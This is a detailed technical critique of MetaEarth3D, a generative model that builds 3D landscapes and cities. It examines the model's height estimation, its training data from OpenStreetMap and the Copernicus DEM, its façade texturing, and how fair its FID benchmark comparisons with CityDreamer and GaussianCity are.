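In MetaEarth3D's last pass, each window covers only 256 metres. A 10-kilometre river crosses nearly 80 of them, and none contains enough of the river to determine its course, so the course has to come from the coarse image. At 64 metres per pixel, a river 200 metres wide is about three pixels across, so the coarse image already shows its path and the later passes only need to add banks and sandbars.

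A road 10 metres wide is much harder because it covers about a sixth of a coarse pixel and may not show up at all, so the network has to invent its route. In the 17-square-kilometre example, the first pass uses a single window 4 kilometres wide, which lets the network lay out the main roads together. A larger scene needs several windows in the first pass. If the shared noise works, two neighbouring windows produce the same piece of road where they overlap, and each continues it on its own side. But nothing makes that road lead to a town 20 kilometres away. Neither Beihang paper tests whether long roads connect sensibly, and the seam gradient can't detect a road that joins smoothly but then ends in a field.

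Heights have a similar problem. A meadow at 200 metres above sea level can look much like one at 1,200 metres, and MetaEarth3D's height network receives only the overhead image and a fixed instruction. Goslin's terrain model also receives a coarse grid of rough elevations for each tile, with cells about 23 kilometres wide. MetaEarth3D's published design has no equivalent, so its height maps could join smoothly while the general level drifts over long distances, and a river could flow uphill.

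### Starting from text alone

The text-to-image network produces a picture 256 pixels wide, which covers about 268 square kilometres at 64 metres per pixel. Refining all of it to 1 metre per pixel would take 17,139 windows, by the same arithmetic as before. *MetaEarth3D* describes no way to extend this first picture, so a scene that starts from it can't cover a larger area. The team's 4,300-square-kilometre terrain is 16 times as large, so it almost certainly started from a satellite image or a larger picture.

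The group has a possible solution in outpainting, which means generating new ground along the edge of an existing picture. Liu and colleagues used it to extend Text2Earth's images, and the user can supply a new prompt for each extension. One example follows a river across 3,500 by 1,100 pixels, and another passes from farmland through forest, wetland and desert to the sea. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of these extensions, and the outpainting methods that Bar-Tal and colleagues tested produced worse results farther from the original picture.

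MultiDiffusion could also enlarge the first picture without retraining. But if every window gets the prompt "a city beside a lake", the result may well contain many cities and lakes instead of one of each. Giving each area its own prompt would help, but the user would then have to plan the geography by hand.

When MetaEarth3D starts from a satellite image, the rivers, coasts and mountain ranges in it already fit together, so the generated landscape's large-scale coherence comes mostly from the real Earth.

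## Estimating heights from an overhead image

An overhead image doesn't determine the heights of the things in it. From straight above, a flat grey roof looks the same at 10 metres as at 40. MetaEarth3D's height network uses shadows and other clues to produce one of many plausible sets of heights. The team's tests suggest that the overall mix of heights is realistic, but they don't measure the network's error at any particular point.

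### Clues to height

Shadows are the most direct clue. On flat ground, the relationship is:

height = shadow length × tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

A building that casts a 30-metre shadow is about 17 metres tall if the sun was 30 degrees above the horizon, and about 52 metres tall if the sun was at 60 degrees. The rest of the picture can narrow down the sun's angle. If ordinary houses nearby have short shadows, the sun was probably high. Shadows that fall across slopes or other buildings are harder to interpret.

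*MetaEarth3D* also lists perspective distortion as a clue. A perfectly orthographic image has none, but satellites often photograph the ground at a slight angle, which makes tall buildings appear to lean. At 10 degrees from the vertical, the roof of a 30-metre building shifts about 5 metres from its base, or five pixels at the finest resolution.

The type of object also gives a clue to its height, since garages are low and office towers are tall. In open country, shading shows which slopes are steep and rivers mark the low ground, but little in the picture indicates the altitude of the whole area. The paper calls the task "theoretically ill-posed", meaning that the same image can fit more than one set of heights.

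### How the height network works

The network is a latent diffusion model. The software stacks the compressed overhead image with a noisy compressed height map, pairing each cell of the map with the matching part of the image. In Stable Diffusion's format, the network would receive eight numbers per cell, four from the image and four from the height map. The decoded result is a greyscale image in which brightness represents height.

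The network also receives the same written instruction every time: "predict the heights of prominent features". Its training minimises this quantity:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ, x)‖² ]

Here z_t is the compressed height map after t steps of added noise, x is the overhead image and τ is the instruction. ε is the noise in the map, ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise, and E is the average over training examples.

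This loss measures errors in the noise rather than in metres, so the model behaves differently from a network trained to predict heights directly. Suppose half of all roofs with a certain appearance are 20 metres high and the other half are 40. A network that minimises the squared error in height would predict 30 metres for all of them, which is 10 metres off for every roof. A well-trained diffusion model would produce 20 about half the time and 40 the other half. The resulting city is more realistic, but the root-mean-square error is about 14 metres instead of 10.

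The design comes from *InstructCV* by Gan, Park and colleagues (2023). They retrained Stable Diffusion to perform four tasks on photographs, including finding objects and estimating depth (distance from the camera). A written instruction selected the task, and the model returned its answer as a picture. On photographs of rooms, its depth estimates had a root-mean-square error of about 0.3 metres, slightly better than two specialised depth models.

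That is a good record for the design, but a photograph of a room has strong perspective, which a satellite image mostly lacks. Gan and colleagues also found that when the picture had too much influence relative to the instruction, the output was a recoloured copy of the photograph whose colours didn't represent depth. In a height map, a similar fault could turn road markings into ridges. The Beihang team doesn't report its settings for the balance between picture and instruction.

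InstructCV needed instructions because it had several tasks. MetaEarth3D's height network has only one, so its instruction is always the same sentence and adds no information about the scene. Ground resolution might be a more useful input. The refinement network receives it, but the height network apparently doesn't and so has to infer from the image alone whether the area is 4 kilometres of hills or 256 metres of city.

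### Where the training heights come from

The team trained the network on about 1.2 million height maps, which it matched to satellite images by latitude and longitude. The terrain maps have a resolution of 16 metres per pixel and come from the Copernicus DEM, a global elevation dataset from the European Space Agency. The city maps, at 1 metre per pixel, cover about 8,000 square kilometres in 79 major cities. The team derived them from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit.

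The paper doesn't give the number of maps of each kind. An area of 8,000 square kilometres would yield about 122,000 non-overlapping city maps of 256 by 256 pixels, or a tenth of the total.

The terrain data are less detailed than their 16-metre grid suggests. The team used the version of the Copernicus DEM with points about 30 metres apart, so the grid values are partly interpolated. Despite its name, this dataset also includes the tops of forests and buildings, though that makes little difference in a mountain range.

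The city data raise more serious questions, because OpenStreetMap contains building outlines and not a measured surface. Contributors can add a building's height or its number of floors, but most don't. Biljecki, Chow and Lee (2023), in *Quality of crowdsourced geospatial building information*, examined all 507 million buildings then on the map. Only 2.9% had a height, and 7% had either a height or a floor count. Coverage varied enormously from place to place:

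| Area | Buildings on the map | Share with a height |
|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn, New York | 342,980 | 99.41% |
| Tijuana, Mexico | 1,239,298 | 99.39% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona (includes Phoenix) | 1,184,801 | 0.0187% |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh | 926,498 | 0.0185% |

OpenStreetMap's building heights are more complete in city centres than they are globally. A comparison of data sources in *VoxCity* (2025), which describes software for building 3D city models, gives their completeness in city centres as 24%. Many buildings are missing from the map altogether. In *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*, Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) estimated that building outlines were more than 80% complete in 1,848 of 13,189 urban areas and less than 20% complete in 9,163.

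The Beihang team may have picked its 79 cities because their data were good, but *MetaEarth3D* doesn't explain the choice or how the team handled buildings with no recorded height. If the team left those heights at zero, the network would have learned that some buildings are level with the ground. If the team gave them all a standard height, the network would have learned to make too many buildings that tall.

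There is less evidence on accuracy. Biljecki and colleagues compared a sample of buildings with Google Street View and found that the number of floors was correct for 72.2% of them and within one floor, or roughly 3 metres, for 93.3%. They didn't check heights in metres, and *VoxCity* gives no accuracy figure for those heights either.

Even a correct OpenStreetMap entry gives only one height for a whole building. Fewer than 1% of buildings have a recorded roof shape, so most of the training buildings are probably boxes with flat tops. OpenStreetMap also isn't a source of ground elevations. Unless the team added them from elsewhere, the team's city maps give heights above street level, and a generated San Francisco would have no hills. Trees probably have no height in these maps either, so a park would be a flat picture of treetops.

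Heights estimated from satellite images could fill the gaps. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides such estimates for 2.68 billion buildings, with typical errors between 1.5 and 8.9 metres depending on the continent. The researchers trained their system on lidar (laser measurements from aircraft), but had none from Africa.

### Turning grey levels back into metres

The team stores each height in the training maps as an 8-bit integer, which has 256 possible values. If the heights in a map span 100 metres, neighbouring values are about 0.4 metres apart, which is fine for a city, but the gap grows to about 16 metres if the heights span 4,000 metres.

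Rounding then shifts a height by up to 8 metres. On a valley floor that rises 1 metre in every 100, the stored map would show flat ground for 1.6 kilometres and then a 16-metre ledge. The network's output can include values between the steps, and smoothing could hide the ledges, but it can't recover a 5-metre riverbank that is missing from the training data.

There is also the problem of getting from grey levels back to metres. The paper states that the team "dynamically normalized" the heights, which most likely means that it stretched each map between its own lowest and highest points:

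stored value = 255 × (height − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A map of low hills between 200 and 300 metres and a map of mountains between 1,000 and 3,000 metres would both use the full range from 0 to 255. A mid-grey pixel would mean 250 metres in the first and about 2,000 metres in the second. To convert pixel values back to metres, the software needs each map's lowest and highest heights, which the network doesn't produce.

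InstructCV avoided this problem with a fixed scale, where 0 meant 0 metres and 255 meant 10 metres. A fixed scale for the whole Earth, from the Dead Sea to Everest, would need steps of about 36 metres. Stretching each map separately gives finer steps in flat country but loses the absolute heights.

Separate scales would also interfere with the team's method for joining tiles. If one tile runs from 200 to 300 metres and its neighbour from 200 to 1,200 metres, a hilltop at 300 metres in their overlap should have the value 255 in the first tile and about 26 in the second. Giving both tiles the same starting noise can't resolve this mismatch.

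The software could stretch and shift the heights in each tile to agree with those in the tile it overlaps, but small errors would accumulate. If the relief in each tile were stretched 1% more than in the one before, the hills would be 64% too tall after 50 tiles. A coarse elevation map of the region, like the one Goslin's terrain model uses, would be a safer guide. The team's 4,300-square-kilometre terrain would need at least 256 tiles at 16 metres per pixel, so the team presumably has some way to match them, though the paper doesn't describe it.

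### The histogram test

To check the generated heights against real ones, the team set aside about 6,000 images at random and compared histograms, which are charts of how often each height occurs. Six charts cover terrain, one for each continent except Antarctica, and three cover buildings in Asia, Europe and North America. According to *MetaEarth3D*, the generated and real charts align closely, even where the real one has several peaks or a long tail of rare, very tall features. The text gives no numerical score for the match.

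A histogram counts heights but ignores where they are. Take a toy grid of nine cells, with heights in metres:

| Row | Real heights | Generated heights |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 30 | 30, 0, 10 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 30 | 30, 0, 10 |
| Bottom | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both grids have five cells at 0 metres, two at 10 and two at 30, so their histograms match. But the tall building is on the wrong side, the low one has moved, and the average error is 13 metres per cell. Errors are even easier to miss in the team's charts, because each one combines images from a whole continent, so missing height in the Alps could cancel out extra height in the Netherlands.

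Choosing test images at random also makes the test easier, because a test image may come from the same city as hundreds of training images, or from a valley next to one in the training set. Keeping whole cities or regions out of training would better show how the network performs in unfamiliar places. The conversion to metres could also have improved the results. If the team set the lowest and highest points of each generated map to match the real one, the ends of the histograms would match automatically.

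The test does rule out some failures, since a network that made every building 10 metres tall or never produced a skyscraper would do badly. Realistic statistics are also a sensible goal for imaginary landscapes, which have no true heights to compare with. But the heights still have to match the image, and a city with towers in the middle of its roads could pass this test. The test images came from a set of real images paired with height maps, so the team could have calculated the error at every point.

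The paper concludes from the matching histograms that MetaEarth3D "does not hallucinate geometry" and instead infers heights from what the image contains. The test can't support that conclusion, since the shuffled grid would pass too. The histograms are some evidence against the model producing heights that are rare or impossible in the real world, but almost no evidence against it adding a hill or a tower that the image doesn't justify. The network is designed to fill in whatever the image doesn't determine, and different starting noise can give the same roof a different height.

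### Measuring the error in metres

In *Sat3DGen*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Qian, Xia and colleagues (2026) described a similar model that turns one satellite image into a 3D scene that a user can view from the street. They trained it on satellite images and street-level panoramas from Chicago, New York and San Francisco, without any measured heights. They then tested it in Seattle, where they could compare its output with a lidar survey point by point.

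Their main measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (predicted height − measured height)² )

N is the number of points. Squaring the differences gives large mistakes extra weight. Qian and colleagues compared their model with Sat2Density++, which they describe as the leading earlier method:

| Measure | Sat2Density++ | Sat3DGen |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 6.76 m | 5.20 m |
| Average error | 4.72 m | 3.47 m |
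| Points within 2.5 m | 49.69% | 62.69% |
| Points within 7.5 m | 83.65% | 88.68% |

The improvement is clear, but more than a third of the points are still off by more than 2.5 metres, almost a full storey. Some of that error comes from the test, because the satellite images and the lidar survey were collected at different times.

The researchers removed parts of the model to see which ones helped. Without any of the new components, the RMSE was 6.21 metres. The most useful addition for height was a separate depth-estimation model, which guided the shapes of the roofs during training. Leaving it out of an otherwise nearly complete version raised the RMSE from 5.23 to 5.75 metres.

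These results show that a height test in metres is practical, at least in a city with good lidar data. MetaEarth3D has no comparable score, so the results don't establish that Sat3DGen is more accurate. Sat3DGen also has a much narrower purpose. It assumes that the ground is locally flat, and its large-area demonstration covers about 150 by 150 metres. Since Sat3DGen and GlobalBuildingAtlas both have errors of several metres, it would be surprising if MetaEarth3D's heights were much more accurate.

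RMSE can also favour a featureless surface. In the toy grid, the shuffled heights have an RMSE of 17.6 metres, while a flat slab at the average height of 8.9 metres would have a lower RMSE of 12.0 metres but fail the histogram test completely. A generator like MetaEarth3D should pass both kinds of test.

### What one height per point leaves out

A height grid has only one value per point, so even perfectly accurate heights would leave out the open space under bridges and overhangs. As a result, a virtual drone cannot fly under a bridge.

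Bridges in MetaEarth3D's cities may lie flat on the water. If the team built the city maps only from OpenStreetMap's building outlines, bridges would have had no height in the training data, and the network would have learned to give them none.

Walls can't be perfectly vertical either, because the surface needs some horizontal distance to rise from one cell to the next. With cells 1 metre apart, the wall of a 30-metre building leans by about 2 degrees, too little to notice. The wall of a 3-metre garage leans by 18 degrees and looks more like a steep bank.

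Sat3DGen doesn't have this limit. It stores a density for every point in a 3D volume, so it can represent open space beneath something solid. To prevent floating debris, Qian and colleagues added a penalty during training for material that is much denser than the material just below it. The penalty ignores small increases in density to allow bridges and tree crowns. With this tolerance, the street views had an FID of 21.60, compared with 24.52 with a strict penalty and 25.90 with no penalty. The researchers didn't test bridges separately.

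Most of the spaces a height grid leaves out are hidden from a drone well above the rooftops. Their absence would be much more noticeable closer to the ground.

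## Adding the building walls that satellites cannot see

After the height stage, MetaEarth3D has a city mesh with detailed roofs and streets but no usable texture on its walls. A fourth network generates eight pictures of the missing façades at once, and projection software copies them onto the mesh. Generating the pictures together makes them more consistent than generating them separately, but they still don't match exactly. Some walls don't appear in any of the eight pictures, and the team doesn't explain how the software covers those.

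### Finding the blank walls

The software first cuts the mesh into blocks small enough to fit in a graphics card's memory. It then places eight virtual cameras in a circle around each block, 45 degrees apart and angled downward, and renders the block from each one.

To find the walls, it checks which way each triangle of the mesh faces. Every triangle has a normal, an arrow of length 1 that points straight out from its surface. A triangle counts as a wall if:

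|n · z_up| < τ

Here n is the normal, z_up is an arrow pointing straight up, and τ is a threshold. The product is the cosine of the triangle's slope angle, so it is 1 for a flat roof and 0 for a vertical wall. Triangles whose product is above τ keep their satellite texture.

The team doesn't report τ, and the choice matters because walls built from a height grid always lean a little. With grid cells 1 metre apart, the values look like this:

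| Surface | Slope | n · z_up |
|---|---|---|
| Flat roof | 0° | 1.00 |
| Pitched roof | 40° | 0.77 |
| Steep hillside | 60° | 0.50 |
| Wall of a 3-metre garage | 72° | 0.32 |
| Wall of a 30-metre building | 88° | 0.03 |

With τ at 0.3, the garage would keep a smeared strip of satellite image on its walls. At 0.6, the hillside would count as a wall, and a network trained on city buildings might add windows to it. A value of 0.4 would classify all five surfaces correctly, but it would still treat a 75-degree rock face as a building wall, so the team presumably skips this stage for natural terrain.

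### What the network receives

The wall network works in a latent space. For each view, the software stacks three things:

input for view i = [noisy picture, rendered view, mask]

Each cell holds nine numbers, or channels, compared with four in ordinary Stable Diffusion. Four are for the noisy picture, four are for the compressed render with its walls blanked out, and one is for the mask that marks where the walls are.

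The roofs and streets in the render are the main clues to what the walls should look like. The team describes no text prompt for this stage, so users apparently can't request a particular kind of wall, such as red brick.

The nine channels don't include depth, which similar systems use. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Text-Guided Texturing by Synchronized Multi-View Diffusion*, guide their image generator with maps of an object's depth or surface directions. The city façade generator in *MeSS* (2025) takes depth, surface directions and object labels as input. On a detailed 3D model of central Munich, it produced doors and windows that lined up with those in the mesh.

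MetaEarth3D's mask records only whether a cell belongs to a wall. Where two walls meet at a corner, or one tower stands in front of another, the masks merge into a single patch. The network must use the surrounding roofs and ground to infer where one wall ends. A depth channel would probably help, but the team would need matching depth maps for its training pictures.

Narrow walls may cause trouble too, because the software shrinks the mask to fit the compressed picture. At Stable Diffusion's compression, a wall 5 pixels wide doesn't fill one cell. *MeSS* reports that shrunken masks caused visible streaks in narrow areas with an alternative filling method it tested. MetaEarth3D's network trains with the mask as an input, which might reduce the problem.

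### Making eight pictures agree

Earlier texturing methods often worked on one view at a time. They generated a picture of the front of an object, copied it onto the surface, turned the object a little and filled in the next gap. Small errors built up, and the last views often didn't match the first. Liu, Xie and colleagues generated all the views together. On objects such as shoes and statues, their method had an FID of 50.26, against 71.20 and 74.36 for two methods that worked view by view.

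MetaEarth3D also generates its views together, with a network adapted from a video generator. *AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned Stable Diffusion into a video model by adding attention layers that pass information between frames. The original image layers still process each frame separately. The Beihang team treats its eight views as frames filmed by a camera circling the block.

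Attention takes no account of order unless the input includes it. Guo and colleagues therefore had to add a signal for each frame's position in the video. MetaEarth3D adds a learned vector, called a viewpoint embedding, for each of the eight camera positions:

features(i) = Conv(input(i)) + e(i)

Conv is the network's first layer and e(i) is the vector for view i. The cameras are always arranged the same way, so a number from 1 to 8 is enough to identify each one. But that number doesn't encode a camera's height or tilt, so the team would probably have to retrain the network to use twelve cameras or a lower orbit.

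The attention layers then combine information from neighbouring views:

output(i) = softmax(q_i · Kᵀ / √d) · V

The query q_i comes from view i, and the keys K and values V come only from views i − 1, i and i + 1. The length of the query is d. The eight views form a circle, so view 1's neighbours are views 8 and 2. Counting each view paired with itself, this involves 24 pairs instead of the 64 in full attention.

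The team justifies the restriction by arguing that distant views show different walls and mostly add noise. Liu, Xie and colleagues provide some support for this, since they saw detail lost when each view drew on many others. Opposite sides of a building can still influence each other indirectly, because information moves one view further with each attention layer, and four layers are enough to reach the far side of the circle.

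*MetaEarth3D* is less clear about which parts of the neighbouring views the network compares, and its description fits two designs. The network might compare only the same position in each view, as AnimateDiff's added attention does across video frames. That suits video because most things move only slightly between frames. Between cameras 45 degrees apart, however, a corner 50 metres from the centre of the block can shift sideways by 38 metres, so the network might compare a façade in one view with a car park in the next. Comparing every position with every other would avoid this but take far more computation.

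### A million pictures of façades

The training set has about 1 million pictures of 116 cities from Google Earth Studio. The virtual camera took 40 pictures on each circular flight, so there were roughly 25,000 flights, or about 215 per city. The pictures on each flight are 9 degrees apart, so taking every fifth one gives a set of eight at the right spacing of 45 degrees.

Each picture has a mask that marks its walls. During training, the software blanks out the walls and the network learns to restore them. The share of wall area varies widely between pictures, so the set includes both sparse suburbs and dense centres.

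Google Earth images are good for learning consistency, because a façade in Google's 3D model keeps its colours from every angle. However, any smeared walls in that model also end up in the training data. The roofs and streets in the training images also come from reconstructions of real places, whereas the finished system works from generated images laid over simplified buildings. This difference could make the walls worse in practice than they are on the training images.

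The network can also reproduce the sunlight and shadows on real façades as part of the wall textures. Liu, Xie and colleagues report this fault in their own textures, which may look wrong under new lighting. If a game developer moved the sun in a MetaEarth3D city, the old shadows could remain on the walls.

### Copying the pictures onto the mesh

The last step is called baking. The software lays the walls out flat on a large image, the texture atlas, and fills it in pixel by pixel. For each pixel, it finds the matching point P on the mesh and calculates where that point appears in each of the eight pictures:

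s · x = K [R | t] P

R rotates the point and t shifts it into the camera's coordinates. K converts the result to pixels, s is the depth, and x is the position in the picture. For example, if a point is 200 metres in front of the camera and 20 metres to the right, and the focal length is 500 pixels, the point appears 500 × 20 / 200 = 50 pixels to the right of the picture's centre.

Another building may be in the way, so the software also keeps a Z-buffer, a record of the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel of the picture. If the point is 200 metres away but the recorded distance is 170 metres, something is blocking it, and the software rules out that view.

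Among the remaining views, it picks the one that faces the surface most directly:

k* = argmax (n · d_k)

Here d_k is an arrow from the point towards camera k. Suppose a wall faces 10 degrees away from camera 1 and 35 degrees away from camera 2. Ignoring the downward tilt, the products are 0.98 and 0.82, so the colour comes from camera 1.

Liu, Xie and colleagues instead blend the views, giving the most weight to the one that faces the wall most directly. Blending softens the joins, but if two views show windows in different places, the wall can end up with faint copies of both sets. Using a single view keeps the windows sharp but leaves a hard line wherever the chosen view changes.

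The choice of picture should rarely change along a flat wall. But a wall at an angle to the height grid becomes a row of small steps, whose triangles can face different directions, so the software could switch between two pictures every few metres along the same façade. Smoothing the normals first would help, though the team doesn't mention doing so.

### Two kinds of consistency

The team's claim of "absolute multi-view consistency" is true in the sense that a building looks the same when the camera flies away and comes back, because its colours are fixed to the mesh. Video world models generate each frame anew, so a building's appearance can drift. But any textured mesh has this consistency, even one with badly made walls, so it isn't evidence of how well the wall network works.

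The harder problem is making the eight pictures consistent before baking. If one tower partly blocks another, the left half of a wall may come from camera 1 and the right half from camera 2. If the first picture shows ten floors and the second shows eleven, the rows of windows don't line up in the middle of the wall. Baking copies that mistake onto the mesh, where it shows from every angle.

To measure such conflicts, the team baked the eight pictures onto the mesh, rendered it again from the same cameras, and compared the new pictures with the originals. It used two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between the two sets of pixels:

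PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The number 255 is the highest possible brightness in an ordinary image. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Higher is better for both. The ablation removed the viewpoint embedding and the cross-view attention together:

| Measure | Without both parts | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 27.11 dB | 28.64 dB |
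| Typical pixel error, out of 255 | about 11 | about 9 |
| SSIM | 0.8909 | 0.9076 |

The pixel errors in the middle row are calculated from the PSNR. A gain of 1.53 decibels means about 30% less squared error, because 10 to the power of −0.153 is about 0.70. The SSIM gain is about 15% of the increase needed for a perfect match.

The improvement is useful but modest. The pictures already agreed fairly well without the extra parts, perhaps because the same roofs and streets guide every view. Some of the remaining error may be harmless, since copying a picture onto a mesh and rendering it again blurs it slightly. But if the scores include roofs and streets, which match anyway, the errors on the walls are larger than these averages suggest.

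The test also can't show which of the two parts helped. It measures only agreement, so a city with plain grey walls would score almost perfectly. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that PSNR and SSIM often fail to reflect how good a picture looks to people.

According to *TaoTex* (2026), current methods that texture objects from several views also produce conflicts in fine detail between those views. *An Optimization Framework to Enforce Multi-View Consistency for Texturing 3D Meshes* (2024) addresses such conflicts after generation by selecting the best views, aligning them and stitching them together. The Beihang team could try something similar without retraining its network. It could also blend the views only in the early rounds, so that later rounds could add sharp detail.

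### Courtyards, narrow streets and block borders

If the eight cameras look down at 45 degrees, none of them can see the bottom 16 metres of the walls in a square courtyard 10 metres wide inside a building 30 metres tall. A line of sight over the roof drops 1 metre for every metre it travels across the courtyard, and it can travel at most 14 metres, along the diagonal, before it hits a wall.

A camera looking along a narrow street can capture the lower walls, but only at a sharp angle that squeezes a wide façade into a few pixels. *DirectUV* (2026) identifies both hidden and sharply angled surfaces as problems for any method that relies on a fixed set of views.

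The baking formula doesn't give a colour for a point that is out of view of every camera. The team says its approach avoids holes, and looking up a colour for every pixel of the atlas does prevent small gaps between projected pixels, but it can't provide the colours of a façade that isn't in any picture. The software may leave such walls blank or stretch nearby colours over them.

This may not matter much for a drone above the rooftops, since a camera with a similar tilt can't capture those walls either, but a camera pointing more steeply can. At 60 degrees, a line of sight straight across the courtyard reaches 17 metres down, below the part that the original cameras covered.

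*MV2UV* (2026) offers a possible remedy by filling the hidden areas in the flattened texture itself. The method produced sensible completions when its researchers tested it on ten objects with hidden surfaces. But according to the survey, networks that generate flattened textures usually need large collections of textured 3D objects to learn from. The Beihang team set out to avoid that need.

Borders between blocks are another weak point. The team shares starting noise between neighbouring satellite tiles and height maps, but doesn't describe doing the same for walls. If an apartment building straddles a border, one half could get brick and the other glass. The block size isn't public. If each block were 256 metres wide, a 17-square-kilometre city would have 256 blocks and about 120 kilometres of internal borders.

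Cutting the mesh along streets would avoid splitting most buildings. Another option would be to leave the finished walls of one block visible when generating the next, so that the network could continue them, but the result would then depend on the order in which the blocks were generated. The reported PSNR and SSIM scores don't measure whether walls match between neighbouring blocks, because they compare only the eight views within a set.

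## How the finished scenes scored in tests

The Beihang team tested complete 3D scenes by comparing views of generated New York districts with Google Earth images, and by asking 50 experts and an AI model to rate scenes from four systems. MetaEarth3D came first in both tests. Its scenes probably look better than those of the older systems, but the New York test didn't give every system the same task, and neither test provides much evidence about deserts or mountains.

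### How FID works

The New York test uses FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two whole sets of pictures. Inception, a network that learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, turns each picture into a list of numbers, usually 2,048 of them. The software then works out the average list for each set, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

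FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The letter r stands for real pictures and g for generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. With only one number per picture, the formula becomes much simpler:

FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)²

Suppose the number measures how many windows a picture seems to contain. If the real pictures average 5 with a spread (standard deviation) of 2, and the generated ones average 4 with a spread of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

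The score depends only on averages and spreads. If half the real pictures had the value 3 and the other half 7, their average would be 5 and their spread 2. A generator whose pictures mostly fall near 5, with the same average and spread, would get a perfect 0 even though no real picture has that value. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) calls FID a convenient stand-in for a true distance between the sets of real and generated pictures, and warns that the result depends on how researchers prepare the pictures and how many they use. MetaEarth3D's FID of 24.51 for satellite images therefore can't be compared with its score for 3D scenes.

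The network behind FID also measures fine detail poorly. A good recogniser should identify a tower in both a sharp picture and a slightly blurred one, so its numbers barely change between the two. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) describes this as a basic mismatch, because people notice texture, sharpness and whether neighbouring details fit together.

### The New York comparison

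The team compared MetaEarth3D with two city generators from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *CityDreamer* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates buildings and their surroundings with separate neural radiance fields. Its successor, GaussianCity, uses Gaussian splatting. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative Gaussian Splatting for Unbounded 3D City Generation* that GaussianCity is better and about 60 times faster than CityDreamer.

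The Beihang team rendered 15,000 views of generated scenes of Manhattan and Brooklyn. MetaEarth3D's FID was 76.04, which is 12.5% lower than GaussianCity's 86.94. The table also lists the other scores that the Singapore group published for the same benchmark. Lower is better in every column.

| System | FID | Depth error | Camera error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneDreamer | 213.56 | 0.152 | 0.186 |
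| PersistentNature | 123.83 | 0.326 | 86.371 |
| CityDreamer | 97.38 | 0.147 | 0.060 |
| GaussianCity | 86.94 | 0.136 | 0.057 |
| MetaEarth3D | 76.04 | not reported | not reported |

The last two columns measure errors in 3D scenes that FID misses. FID treats every view as a separate picture, so a building's windows could change from one frame to the next without worsening the score. To measure camera error, the researchers use standard software to reconstruct the camera's path from the generated frames, then compare it with the true path. Buildings that shift or change make the reconstruction less accurate. To measure depth error, the researchers use a separate network to estimate distances from each picture, then compare them with the distances in the system's own 3D scene.

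PersistentNature has a far better FID than SceneDreamer, which means its individual images look more like New York. But its camera error is more than 460 times as large, so its images don't consistently show the same place.

MetaEarth3D would almost certainly do well on camera error, since its buildings are fixed to a mesh. Depth error would be more informative because it could expose a low block with a picture of a tower on its walls. Comparing pictures is still useful because, as *Sat2RealCity* (2025) points out, CityDreamer outputs only rendered frames and no separate 3D shapes, so researchers can't compare its geometry directly with a mesh.

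The MetaEarth3D paper links its better FID score to "richer visual details". The scenes may have such details, but FID is weak evidence for them because it responds little to fine texture.

### Did the systems take the same test?

The 86.94 score also appears in GaussianCity's paper. Because the test uses randomly chosen frames, a new run would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal, so the Beihang team evidently copied the score. That is normal practice on a shared benchmark, but the scores are comparable only if the new system is evaluated with the same test.

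The real images used in the two groups' tests seem to match. The Singapore group collected 24,000 images in Google Earth Studio, on 400 circular flights over Manhattan and Brooklyn, and the benchmark draws 15,000 of them at random. The Beihang team also used this set and says it followed CityDreamer's settings.

MetaEarth3D and CityDreamer were probably tested on different kinds of input. Xie and colleagues used CityDreamer to generate 1,024 city layouts, each in 20 styles. They made a 40-frame flight through every version, which gives more than 800,000 frames to choose from. The layout generator was trained on 80 cities around the world, so its street plans didn't have to look like New York's. The Beihang team "selected Manhattan and Brooklyn as the test sites", which suggests that they started from real satellite images of them, although they don't say so. Central Park would be visible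 in such images even at 64 metres per pixel, where it is about 12 pixels wide. MetaEarth3D would then have been given the real parks and shorelines, while CityDreamer's were generated.

The camera paths are also uncertain. The real images come from cameras between 112 and 884 metres up. CityDreamer's test allowed "any possible camera trajectory", and the Beihang team used "diverse, randomly sampled" ones, without giving heights or angles. A steep view shows mainly roofs and streets, which MetaEarth3D takes from its detailed satellite image, while a shallow view shows more walls. A different mix of angles could easily change the FID even if the scenes stayed the same.

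Small changes to this benchmark can greatly affect scores. In a follow-up paper, *Compositional Generative Model of Unbounded 4D Cities*, Xie, Chen and colleagues added vehicles to the scenes and reported an FID of 232.2 for SceneDreamer, up from 213.56. That difference of almost 19 points is larger than MetaEarth3D's lead of 10.9.

However, the lead is too big to be random noise. Xie and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the points in GaussianCity, and the FIDs differed by less than one point (86.94, 86.72 and 86.28). The older systems had an advantage too, because they trained on the New York image set that the test images come from. MetaEarth3D had to cover the whole world, although its wall network also learned from Google Earth Studio pictures, and New York may well be among its 116 cities.

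*GS-Voxel* (2026), which describes a newer generator, lists the same copied scores beside its own FID of 28.0 but says they are "not directly comparable" because the real images and camera settings differ. MetaEarth3D's 12.5% needs a similar warning. A fairer test would give every system the same map of Manhattan and render the results along the same camera paths. This should be possible because GaussianCity builds its scenes from a height map and a land-use map.

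### Deserts, mountains and other cities

The team chose New York because CityDreamer and GaussianCity can generate large aerial views only of that city. This makes the comparison fairer to the older systems, but it means the main test of a worldwide model covers about 25 square kilometres.

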